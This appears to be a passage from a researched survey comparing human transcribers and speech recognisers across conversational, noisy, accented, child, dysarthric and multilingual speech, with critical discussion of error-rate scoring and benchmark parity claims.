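Two transcripts with the same error rate can contain different kinds of error. Xiong and colleagues break down their results as follows, using the slightly higher machine error rates from before the revision:

| Errors per 100 words of the reference | Machine, Switchboard | People, Switchboard | Machine, CallHome | People, CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
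| Deletions | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Insertions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All errors | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

Stolcke and Droppo emphasise the similarities. Short words such as "I", "it", "and" and "a" dominate the ten most frequent errors of each type for both the machine and the transcribers. The machine and the transcribers also tended to make more errors on the same speakers. Their error rates for each speaker had a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome (1 would mean one rate predicts the other exactly). The CallHome figure rises to 0.80 when two people who briefly shared a telephone with the main speaker are excluded. The recogniser assumed one speaker on each side of the call and got 37.5% and 64.7% of these two people's words wrong.

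They found one clear exception to the similarity. The machine often wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had hesitated with "uh" or "um", 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome. The transcribers made this mistake only four and five times, respectively. The sounds are alike, but people in conversation need to distinguish them, because a speaker says "uh" to show that they want to go on and "uh-huh" to invite the other person to continue. The confusion accounts for only about 0.2 points of the machine's error rate, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels in the quickly made training transcripts caused part of it.

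Stolcke and Droppo then tested whether people could tell the transcripts apart. Over four days at a 2017 speech-processing conference, they showed visitors the reference transcript for one utterance, with the human transcript and the machine's output side by side and the errors highlighted. They used only utterances where the two transcripts differed and at least one was wrong. The visitors correctly identified the human transcript in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

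This is weak evidence that the errors are alike. With 353 trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 58%. The visitors could play as many rounds as they liked, and the researchers told them about the "uh-huh" confusion, but they couldn't hear the recordings because audio playback wasn't working. The experiment also has little bearing on quality, since a reader who can't tell whether a person or a machine made an error may still find one transcript more misleading than the other.

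Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, re-analysed the same transcripts and found larger differences. They objected that lists of the most frequent errors mostly reflect which words are common in English, so any two transcribers would have similar lists. They therefore sorted the words into three classes: content words such as nouns, function words such as "the", and conversational words such as "uh-huh" and "well". They then divided the errors in each class by the number of words of that class in the reference.

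People were more likely to leave a word out, and the machine was more likely to replace it with a wrong one. The gap was widest for conversational words, of which people missed 8% on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. On CallHome, the machine was 80% more likely than people to misrecognise a content word and about three times as likely to insert one. For instance, it transcribed "jazzercise" as "jazz exercise".

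Someone who reads a transcript for its content will hardly notice a missing "uh-huh" but may be misled by a wrong noun, so a human transcript might serve that reader better than a machine's at the same error rate. But Mansfield and colleagues point out that a machine taking part in a conversation needs the small words to know when to speak. Human listeners seem to use these words even when they fail to write them down, so a machine may have to transcribe better than people to converse as well as they do.

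Mansfield and colleagues found no sign that the machine's substitutions made less sense than the transcribers'. They used a language model to measure how predictable each wrong word was in its context, compared with the word the speaker had said. The wrong words tended to be more predictable, and this tendency was stronger for the machine than for the transcribers. The researchers caution that their language model resembled the recogniser's, which may have made the machine's substitutions look more natural.

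Microsoft's human transcripts, which tended to omit words, all came from one vendor. IBM's best transcriber omitted far fewer words on CallHome, so the size of the difference probably depends largely on how Microsoft's vendor worked. The tendency itself looks more general, since Faria and colleagues also found it in transcripts from commercial services in 2022.

### Errors in the reference transcript

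Mansfield and colleagues also could not reproduce the original error rates, because Stolcke and Droppo had not described in detail how they adjusted the transcripts before scoring. Under Mansfield and colleagues' own rules, the same Switchboard transcripts had error rates of 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the machine, about a percentage point above the published rates. One likely cause is that they counted a contraction such as "I'm" as one word instead of two. On CallHome the rates were 14.0% for people and 12.9% for the machine, a larger lead for the machine than Microsoft had reported. Two of their three significance tests again found no significant difference between people and machine, but the third, which compared the number of errors in each utterance, favoured the machine.

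Scoring rules alone could change an error rate by one point, which is more than the 0.8-point difference between Microsoft's and IBM's human error rates on Switchboard. They could therefore produce the differences at issue in the dispute over who the human transcribers were.

Faria and colleagues corrected the Switchboard reference itself, hiring a professional linguist to check it against the recordings. They found that the great majority of the necessary changes involved contractions rather than misheard words. A script that came with the test set had expanded every contraction in the reference, whatever the speaker said. The scoring software then expanded contractions too, which often made one mistake count as two. For example, if a speaker says "he's" and the recogniser writes "his", the software compares "his" with "he is" and counts a substitution and a deletion.

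IBM's system, the best research system in the comparison by Faria and colleagues, had an error rate of 4.39% before the reference was corrected and 2.72% after, a drop of almost two-fifths. The error rates of the five other recognisers fell by 1.8 to 2.4 points. These reductions differ by up to 0.7 points between systems, which is more than enough to reverse a lead of the size that Microsoft claimed. Faria and colleagues did not rescore the human transcripts of 2016 and 2017, so their work doesn't show who would have won under the corrected reference.

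Faria and colleagues bought new transcripts of the Switchboard calls from commercial transcription services and compared them with the output of speech recognisers. They also relaxed the scoring rules, for example by not counting omitted acknowledgements as errors. The human error rates were 4.33% for the most expensive service, at $2.75 a minute, and 4.84% for another at $1.25. Two more transcripts, one of them sold as a first draft, had error rates of 11.7% and 13.0%. These two did not identify the speakers, so they had to be scored against a merged version of the two sides of each call, which may have mishandled passages where both people spoke at once.

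Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rate of the commercial systems, 4.50%, which was between the rates of the two better human services. It received whole recordings, whereas researchers normally give their systems calls already cut into utterances, as Microsoft did in 2016. Faria and colleagues found that cutting the calls beforehand makes the task easier, lowering the error rate of Google's service from 6.42% to 5.09%.

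IBM's research system had an error rate of 2.30%, about half that of the best human service. Machines had a far smaller lead over people in the earlier comparisons on Switchboard. The linguist who corrected the reference had consulted the human services' transcripts but none of the machines', which if anything should have favoured the human services. But the research system had the advantage of receiving calls already cut into utterances. Its developers had also acknowledged that most of the test speakers appear in its training data and that they had tuned some of its settings on the test set. The result is therefore good evidence that a machine can beat commercial transcribers on these calls, but much weaker evidence about calls from speakers who are not in its training data.

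Transcribers often leave out stutters and other words that carry little meaning, so Faria and colleagues also measured precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct. Omissions do not lower precision. The four human transcripts had precisions of 97.2% to 97.5%, even though their error rates differed by a factor of three. The commercial recognisers that received whole recordings reached at most 96.4%, so Microsoft's was less precise than the people despite its similar error rate. IBM's research system scored 98.1%, so its lead did not come only from the words that people had left out.

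## Listening experiments with noise and unfamiliar speakers

Machines and professional transcribers both made more errors on CallHome than on Switchboard. But the two collections differ in speakers, topics and manner of talking all at once, so the scores can't show which difference mattered. A listening experiment changes one condition and keeps the others fixed. To study noise, for example, researchers start with clean recordings whose words they know, add noise at a chosen level, and give the same sound files to people and to a recogniser. They state the level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which compares the power of the speech, $P_s$, with that of the noise, $P_n$:

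$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −2.5 dB the noise has almost 1.8 times the power of the speech.

Listeners remember sentences, so experimenters try not to play anyone the same sentence at two noise levels. They also include some clean recordings to measure how many errors people make by mistyping or losing concentration when they can hear well. The increase in errors from clean to noisy speech then shows how much the noise reduced accuracy.

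### Background noise

Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues (1996), in *Benchmarking human performance for continuous speech recognition*, called it "a well-established fact" that people outperformed computers by orders of magnitude on a wide range of speech tasks. Lippmann's comparison a year later supports this. But Deshmukh and colleagues also noted that few extensive comparisons existed for large vocabularies and heavy noise, so the belief that people coped far better with noise was less well supported than their confident wording implies.

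*Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reproduces the old pattern with older recognisers and reverses it with newer ones. Twenty participants transcribed English sentences from a set of 30 recordings averaging 11 seconds. They could pause and replay the sound, and could mark speech as incomprehensible. They heard some recordings clean, some with noise, and some after one of five noise-removal programs had processed them. The signal-to-noise ratio for the noisy speech was between −2.5 and 10 dB. The researchers included the noise-removal programs because they mainly wanted to know which recogniser could stand in for human listeners when developers test such software.

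The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate. The last column gives the best and worst results among the five noise-removal programs.

| Listener or recogniser | Clean | With noise | After noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% to 69.0% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 72.7% to 59.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% to 68.5% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% to 64.4% |
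| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% to 77.9% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% to 73.4% |

QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0, two designs from 2020, were about as accurate as people on clean speech, but noise lowered their accuracy by 36 and 26 percentage points, compared with fewer than 10 for people. Noise lowered Parakeet's accuracy by only 2 points and that of Whisper Large v3 Turbo, a recent version of OpenAI's recogniser, by 4. In noise, people got 14.4% of the words wrong, almost three times Parakeet's 5.0%.

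De Oliveira and colleagues link the newer recognisers' strength to training on very large amounts of noisy speech and to a built-in language model. The two older recognisers have no built-in language model. Developers often add a separate one, but the researchers did not, so the experiment probably understates what a complete 2020 system could do.

In the paper's figures, Parakeet and the large Whisper models beat people in every condition. The small Whisper Base only matched people in noise, and it did worse than they did on the output of two of the noise-removal programs. The paper's text nevertheless states that all the Whisper and Parakeet models beat people in every condition.

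The averages also leave out the size of Whisper's worst failures. Whisper sometimes repeats the same words in a loop, and on one recording in a larger set this reduced its word accuracy to −2061%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues counted any negative accuracy as zero before averaging, so that a few such cases would not dominate the average. That is reasonable for describing usual performance, but someone relying on a single transcript may care more about the rare failure.

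The human baseline was fairly weak. The paper describes the participants only as coming from "diverse backgrounds", so they were probably not trained transcribers, and some may not have been native speakers. The speakers read scripted sentences with little connection in meaning, which gave listeners few clues to a word they had missed. A computer added the noise afterwards, so the speakers had no reason to raise their voices as people do in a loud room. Careful professionals would probably have narrowed the nine-point gap, but it is large enough that they might not have closed it.

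In another experiment, Eleanor Chodroff and Chloe Patman compared wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3 with native British speakers, in conditions that included pub noise, according to Organisator's *Automatic speech recognition makes great progress*. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that current recognisers are remarkably accurate in noise and sometimes surpass people. Because the listeners were native speakers, a poor command of English can't explain the machines' good results. The university adds that recognisers need enormous amounts of training data, while people acquire comparable skill in less time.

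Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* is a little less favourable to machines. It describes modern recognisers as normal to mildly impaired, relative to human listeners, at recognising speech in noise. Together, the three comparisons suggest that the best recent recognisers are at least close to ordinary listeners in background noise, and sometimes well ahead.

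### Damaged radio signals

People did better when the damage came from a faulty digital signal. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, simulated the radio links of police and firefighters. A synthetic voice read 60 New Jersey licence plates in the NATO spelling alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo"). The researchers compressed each recording with one of two codecs, programs that turn speech into a compact stream of bits, and then corrupted the bits in bursts of varying length. Such errors distort the voice, whereas background noise only adds another sound to it.

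Twenty-nine crowd workers heard each recording once and typed the plate. Google's speech service and two sizes of Whisper transcribed the same recordings, and a program turned their transcripts into plates by matching each word to the most similar code word. The researchers then counted the single-character changes needed to correct each answer.

People were significantly more accurate than Google's service in every condition, and more accurate than Whisper in nearly all of them. Their lead grew as the bursts became longer. Whisper did about as well as people only in the lightest condition. There, both Whisper models were slightly more accurate than people on the emergency-radio codec, and the larger model was slightly less accurate on the other codec, but none of these three differences was significant. One caption in the paper lists that condition as having no bit errors, so Whisper may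 have matched people only when the signal was intact.

The task suited people because, as Deshmukh and colleagues wrote in 1996, familiarity with the subject matter plays a crucial role in human performance. A worker who has heard a few of these recordings knows that every word comes from a short list of code words, and that each plate has a letter, two digits and three letters. The recognisers used a general model of English, which is of little help with a random string. The matching program had the list of code words, but it could only repair a transcript that the recogniser had already produced.

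Google's service lets users supply expected words, but Janak and colleagues did not use this option. A system built for licence plates might therefore do much better. Their experiment is good evidence that people who know what to expect can beat a general-purpose recogniser on badly damaged sound, but weak evidence that machines can't do the task, especially since the tests used recognisers from about 2023.

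### Children, older adults and regional accents

Developers often describe the speech of children and older people as hard to recognise automatically. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a collection of test recordings, still shows a performance gap for both groups in English and Chinese. But a recogniser that does worse on children than on adults may still do as well as a person, since people may also find children harder to understand. Determining whether it does requires a comparison with human listeners.

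Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, compared how well native listeners and several recognisers transcribed Dutch speech by children, older adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of Belgium. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners and in some cases better, with slight differences depending on the speaker's age, regional accent and utterance length. Google Telephony, designed for telephone speech, was the best recogniser. The researchers call the results preliminary. They also compared their selection of recordings with the full test sets and found that the choice of recordings affected the conclusions.

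In a bachelor's thesis, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) played 40 utterances by children aged 7 to 11 to 20 native speakers of Dutch. The children had been talking to a machine, and the listeners heard each utterance once. The listeners' word error rate was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google Telephony and 18.5% for a recogniser that university researchers had trained on about 690 hours of Dutch speech. Neither recogniser's error rate differed significantly from that of the listeners.

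The test used only 40 utterances, so the average difference per sentence between the listeners and Google is uncertain. The thesis's statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in the listeners' favour to about 9 in Google's. Individual speakers also strongly affected the results. The two utterances that listeners found hardest came from the same nine-year-old, and they got 81% of the words wrong in one and 56% in the other.

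Participants heard each clip only once, which may explain much of Google's lead. In a pilot, one participant had an error rate of 20.4% after hearing each clip once and 13.7% when allowed up to three hearings, close to Google's 12.8%. The second round used the same clips right after the first, so part of the improvement may be due to practice. Huisman chose a single hearing because people in conversation can't replay what someone said. That is a fair test of conversational listening, but it would be the wrong baseline for a transcription service. De Oliveira and colleagues let their participants replay the recordings, so a single-hearing limit can't explain their result.

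Half of Huisman's listeners were parents or carers of a Dutch-speaking child, and they did no better than the rest (18.0% against 17.2%). Knowing one's own child's speech may not help much with a stranger's, or the children may have been too old for experience to matter.

*Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers on 300 English sentences, half in a US accent and half in a Spanish one. The accent affected Whisper and the people to a similar degree, but they used context differently. The researchers varied context by ending some sentences predictably ("The farmer milked the cows") and others oddly ("The farmer milked the nose"). Deployed recognisers do transcribe some accents less accurately than others, but this experiment is a reason not to assume that human listeners understand all accents equally well.

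### Severely impaired speech

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which a person has poor control of the muscles used in speaking. *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compares how well strangers and automatic recognisers understood one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. Both the listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers had average word error rates above 70%. After further training on the speaker's own recordings, the recognisers outperformed the listeners, although their word error rates stayed above 23%.

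In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) also included people who knew the speaker, a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. A standard version of Whisper recognised none of the teenager's words. The researchers trained a small Whisper model on Czech speech, on normal speech altered to resemble the teenager's, and finally on about 27 hours of the teenager's own recordings.

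They then played 25 utterances of one to three words to eight strangers and four of the teenager's assistants. They scored the answers by character error rate instead of word error rate, because Czech words have many endings and a small mistake in one would make the whole word count as wrong.

| Listener or recogniser | Character errors per 100 characters |
|---|---|
| Eight strangers, average | 118 |
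| Four assistants, average | 71 |
| Personalised recogniser | 57 |
| Best assistant | 42 |

The recogniser significantly outperformed three of the four assistants, and the fourth significantly outperformed the recogniser. The fourth assistant was also one of the paper's authors and had helped to curate the recordings, so they had a good idea of what the teenager was likely to say and were used to working from sound alone. This person was therefore not a typical carer, but the result is still a useful measure of what an experienced listener can extract from the sound, because the recogniser had also been trained on many hours of the same voice.

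In the experiment, the other assistants could not watch the speaker's lips or check whether they had understood, as they can in daily life. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the recogniser would understand the teenager better than an assistant in the same room. The teenager nevertheless found the system useful, and reported that its delay of about 2.5 seconds was shorter than people usually take to work out what he or she has said.

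### What listeners keep

All these scores treat each word or character as equally important, but listeners don't. Mori, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?*, studied this selective listening with short Japanese utterances recorded in a noisy shopping mall. Each participant saw a picture of the scene, heard one utterance once, and wrote a reply. The researchers then asked them to transcribe the utterance from memory. One person who had heard "Look at this big turnip" wrote the Japanese for something like "Look! It's a big turnip, isn't it?"

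The 246 usable transcripts had almost the same word error rate as the output of Whisper Base, but the errors fell on different words.

| Word error rate | People | Whisper Base | Whisper Large v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 41% | 40% | 12% |
| Content words | 40% | 51% | 14% |
| Function words | 48% | 29% | 14% |

The human transcripts were also closer in meaning to the original than Whisper Base's, as measured by a language model (0.87 against 0.76, where 1 is the highest similarity). People and speech recognition systems can therefore have the same error rate but differ in how much they understand, as Mansfield and colleagues had suggested for professional transcripts. Unlike Mori's participants, however, who were trying to answer, those transcribers were trying to write down every word.

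The size of the effect is less certain. When Mori and colleagues counted characters instead of words, people had a slightly higher error rate on content words than Whisper Base (35% against 31%), which reverses the advantage. The test also can't separate hearing from memory, since someone may hear a function word but forget it while composing a reply. And the comparison didn't use identical sound, because the researchers had used 16 microphones to help clean up the recognisers' version.

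Selective listening does not give people a general advantage over machines either. The larger Whisper model made far fewer errors than people on both kinds of word, and its transcripts were also closer in meaning (0.94). The finding matters most when a person and a machine have similar error rates, which is when someone is likely to claim parity.

People and machines can also respond in opposite ways to the same change in the sound. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a synthetic voice read sentences containing easily confused words such as "peel" and "pill". For French listeners, stretching the speech only around words with the longer vowel cut errors on those words from 60% to 30% in the simpler sentences. The same change barely helped Whisper. Slowing the speech throughout helped Whisper most, but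 it made the French listeners worse at recognising words with the shorter vowel. A machine that matches people on one set of recordings may therefore perform differently from them on another that differs only in the speaker's timing.

### Beyond the short clip

The results of most of these comparisons seem to depend on how much similar sound each side has been exposed to and how well it can predict what the speaker will say. Recent recognisers were trained on huge amounts of noisy speech and can predict likely English sentences, so they do best on ordinary sentences in background noise, especially against untrained listeners. People do best when they know the speaker or the form of the message, as with the Czech assistant and the licence plates. Neither side has a clear lead on Dutch children's speech or regional accents. These two factors don't fully explain the results, since the large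 recognisers also outperform people on speech distorted by noise-removal programs, which was probably rare in their training data.

Short clips take away much of what people use to understand each other. Like Microsoft's transcribers in 2016, most of these listeners heard isolated clips, often from a different speaker each time. They could not see the speaker's face or ask anyone to repeat a word. Nadrchal and colleagues conclude that further progress for their speaker will have to come from the earlier conversation or from seeing the speaker.

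Selecting the clips can make the task easier for both listeners and recognisers. Huisman discarded clips that were hard to hear or contained anything other than Dutch words and hesitations, so the experiment covers children's clearer speech. None of the experiments required listeners or recognisers to follow several people talking at once, which had made NIST's meeting tests so difficult.

Small samples also tend to miss rare failures like Whisper's loops. If a recogniser produced nonsense on one recording in a thousand, a 40-clip test would miss the problem 96% of the time.

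## Speech recognition across datasets, accents and languages since 2017

Baidu's Deep Speech 2 narrowly beat crowd workers on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, in 2015. Its developers suspected that a general-purpose recogniser could improve little further on clean read speech, but the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech later fell by another 73%, to 1.4%, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people on other recordings.

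Radford and colleagues think this happens because the machine has trained on a large amount of speech from LibriSpeech and can exploit its quirks, whereas people usually transcribe it without practice. The human result therefore reflects how well people cope with unfamiliar recordings, and the machine's 1.4% error rate is evidence of a narrower skill than the crowd workers needed.

They tested this by comparing Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech. The two recognisers had the same error rate on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, but Whisper had not been trained on any of the test collections' own training data.

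| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, headset microphones (AMI) | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
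| Average of all 13 sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors on the other collections as a human transcriber did, while the best Whisper models roughly matched that transcriber. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the human baseline was a single person and wav2vec 2.0 again ran without a separate language model. However, the difference between the LibriSpeech-trained recognisers and the best Whisper models is too large for these two problems to explain.

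Whisper was still much less accurate than specialised systems on the kind of speech they were built for. Its word error rate on Switchboard telephone calls was 13.8%, whereas Microsoft had reported 5.1% in 2017 with a system built for such calls. Different scoring rules may explain part of the gap.

### Training on loosely labelled web audio

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet. A typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours. Nobody checked most of the transcripts by hand, but programs discarded those that looked machine-made, such as those all in capitals or without commas, so that Whisper would not learn to imitate other speech recognisers' output. The programs also discarded recordings whose transcripts were in a different language from the speech, unless the transcript was in English. OpenAI used those pairs to train Whisper to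 translate speech into English.

The design is simpler than that of the older recognisers, with no pronunciation dictionary, Markov model or separate language model. An encoder network turns 30 seconds of sound $x$ into a series of vectors, and a decoder network writes the transcript $y$ one piece at a time, choosing each piece from the sound and from what it has already written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, x)$$

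The decoder is therefore a language model that also receives the audio as input. Radford and colleagues suspected that this partly explains Whisper's robustness, but they had not separated its effect from the effect of the varied training audio.

More training data helped less and less in English. Medium-sized models averaged 30.5% error after training on about 3,400 hours, 10.9% after 54,000 hours and 9.9% after the full 680,000. Radford and colleagues suggest that English may have been approaching human level by then, but they also consider that the models may have been too small or trained too briefly.

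To compare Whisper with professionals, OpenAI's researchers sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings, to five transcription services. The most accurate service gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its error rate was 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's. The four purely human services beat Whisper by only a fraction of a point. This is a fairer test of general ability than the 2016 comparison on Switchboard, because OpenAI had not trained Whisper for these recordings. But the sample was small, and the researchers had developed their scoring rules by looking for harmless differences that were counted as Whisper's errors. When they checked those rules against an independent set, the two mostly agreed, but their own rules favored Whisper noticeably more on Switchboard, CallHome and the *Wall Street Journal*. I'd call the result near-parity with commercial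 transcribers on ordinary English recordings.

### Recognisers built on language models

Whisper's decoder was trained only on transcripts. Many newer recognisers connect the encoder to a large language model already trained on a huge amount of text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers, as of March 2026, under the same scoring rules. Six of the ten with the lowest average error on short English clips use a large language model as the decoder. The leader, Cohere's Transcribe, has a decoder without that separate training on text, so a large language model is evidently not essential.

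| Recogniser | Short English clips | Five other European languages | Long English recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 3.83% | 9.73% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen | 5.63% | – | 11.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 2.67% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 3.23% | 8.34% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet v3 | 6.32% | 4.81% | 10.7% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 4.81% | 11.2% |

On short clips, the leader makes 27% fewer errors than Whisper Large v3, which OpenAI released in 2023. Progress since then has been gradual. The ranking also changes from column to column. Canary Qwen is well ahead of Whisper on short clips but level with it on long recordings, where a recogniser has to split the audio and rejoin the pieces. The tests in the second column consist of people reading aloud, while the English ones include meetings and company earnings calls, so the lower error rates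 in that column don't mean that machines recognise German or Spanish better than English.

Speed has improved more than accuracy. Microsoft's 2016 system ran slower than real time, whereas Transcribe takes about seven seconds to process an hour of speech when it handles many clips at once, and an English-only version of Parakeet takes about one second.

The leaderboard includes no human transcribers, so it can't establish parity. Srivastav and colleagues also acknowledge they can't fully rule out that some developers trained on the test recordings. The leaderboard averages results over several datasets, partly so that an implausibly good result on one stands out.

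### More than 1,600 languages

Outside English, accuracy depends heavily on how much transcribed speech is available. Radford and colleagues estimated that Whisper's error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data, and most languages had less than 1,000 hours. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to cover over 1,600 languages, including more than 500 that no recogniser had supported before.

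Meta first trained an encoder on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. The training program hid stretches of sound, and the network had to pick the right content for each gap from among 100 wrong alternatives. This teaches it about speech sounds before it has to learn any spelling, so it then needs fewer transcribed hours. The results are character error rates:

| Language group | Languages tested | Average character error | Languages at 10% or below |
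|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 83 | 2.0% | 99% |
| Andes | 67 | 2.0% | 99% |
| Caucasus | 35 | 3.9% | 100% |
| Nilo-Saharan | 56 | 4.4% | 89% |
| North America | 42 | 4.8% | 88% |
| Austronesian | 239 | 5.1% | 81% |
| Austroasiatic | 35 | 5.4% | 89% |
| New Guinea | 77 | 5.5% | 82% |
| Dravidian | 22 | 7.3% | 82% |
| Mesoamerica | 159 | 7.8% | 72% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 65 | 8.2% | 80% |
| Indo-European | 209 | 9.1% | 74% |
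| Atlantic-Congo | 389 | 9.3% | 72% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 92 | 11.8% | 66% |

The table's better results for Amazonian languages than for Indo-European ones are probably due to differences in the recordings. One of the main test collections has a handful of speakers per language, recorded in good conditions, while others contain many speakers and everyday noise. In one experiment, the same Meta recogniser had a character error rate of 2.9% on the first kind of collection and 20.3% on Meta's own more varied recordings. The languages also differed, and Keren and colleagues warn against comparing results across collections. The table is therefore better evidence of how widely speech recognition now works than of which languages are hard to recognise.

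The languages differ more clearly by amount of training data. Among those with at least ten hours of transcribed speech, about 95% had a character error rate below 10%. The 546 languages with less had an average rate of 18.0%, and only 36% of them were below 10%. Even 10% is a loose standard, because if the errors fell at random in five-letter words, about four words in ten would contain at least one. The real share would be lower because errors tend to cluster.

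Averages across languages can also mislead about which recogniser is better. On 81 languages that both support, Whisper Large v3 had an average character error rate of 22.6%, against 5.6% for Meta's recogniser, but much of the gap comes from a set of languages that Whisper handles very badly. Meta's recogniser did better on 65 of the 81. In another test, on eight widely used European languages, Whisper was slightly ahead, at 2.0% against 2.4%.

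None of these figures is a parity result, because they don't compare the systems with a second human transcriber. A human baseline would be hard to define for many of the smaller languages. They are mainly spoken and have few settled spelling rules, so two fluent speakers might write the same sentence differently and both be right.

### Dialects and non-native speakers

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on American speakers. According to the summary in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), all five had higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers, with a particularly large gap for speakers of African American English. A later comparison of four varieties of English from the Pacific Northwest found the fewest errors for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano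 English.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* attributes the disparities mainly to training data, which comes disproportionately from white speakers of standard American English. Grammar also contributes. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, and recognisers often misinterpret or ignore this use of "be". If a recogniser drops the word, a scoring program counts only one error, even though the transcript no longer conveys that she works regularly.

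Racial disparities in speech recognition persist. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) was still auditing commercial recognisers for bias, and *This Wasn't Made for Me* describes the disparities as consistently documented. Whisper's results suggest that broader training helps, since it made less than half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 on the CORAAL interviews. Its 16.2% error rate there is still four times its rate on TED talks, but interviews also differ from talks in style and recording quality, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to dialect. The Open ASR Leaderboard includes 159 hours of CORAAL in its test of long recordings, but the average score alone does not show how a recogniser performed on them.

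As with children's speech, such gaps don't show whether a recogniser is worse than a human transcriber. A sensible baseline would be a transcriber who speaks the dialect.

Recent results for non-native English look much better than one might expect. McGuire tested five recognisers on recordings by 24 speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. He measured the match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator. With $H$ for the number of correct words, it is

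$$\text{MER} = \frac{S + D + I}{S + D + I + H}$$

so it can never exceed 100%. The two best recognisers, Whisper and AssemblyAI's, scored 5.4% and 5.6% on sentences read aloud, and the best on unscripted storytelling, Rev AI's, scored 6.3%. McGuire describes the results for read speech as approaching human accuracy, but the human error rates he cites come from native speakers on other recordings.

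Dutch results are far worse. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a small version of Whisper on different groups reading aloud. They then trained it further on about 430 hours of speech by native Dutch adults and tested it again:

| Speakers | Whisper Small | After further training on native adults |
|---|---|---|
| Native adults | 17.1% | 7.8% |
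| Native teenagers | 25.5% | 22.4% |
| Native adults over 65 | 34.1% | 28.2% |
| Native children | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Non-native teenagers | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| Non-native adults | 58.1% | 60.8% |

The extra training more than halved the error rate for native adults but made the recogniser slightly worse for children and non-native speakers. A developer who tested only on native adults would have reported a large improvement and missed the decline. The native adults' recordings were news broadcasts from a different collection, which may explain part of their advantage, and larger recognisers would do better overall. Still, the problem is similar to the one with LibriSpeech, except that the differences are between groups of speakers rather than collections of recordings.

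Patel and colleagues also describe an English recogniser that had an error rate of 2.4% on LibriSpeech but got 34.3% of the words wrong across 12 groups of more varied speakers. A model trained on up to two million hours of varied speech, and then tuned further, reduced this to 7.2%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the training data, which developers can change.

### Children, meetings and distant microphones

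In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on two collections of Dutch children's speech. The best overall was a medium-sized Whisper model that they had trained further on children's speech. Its error rate was 5.54% on one collection and 70.37% on the other.

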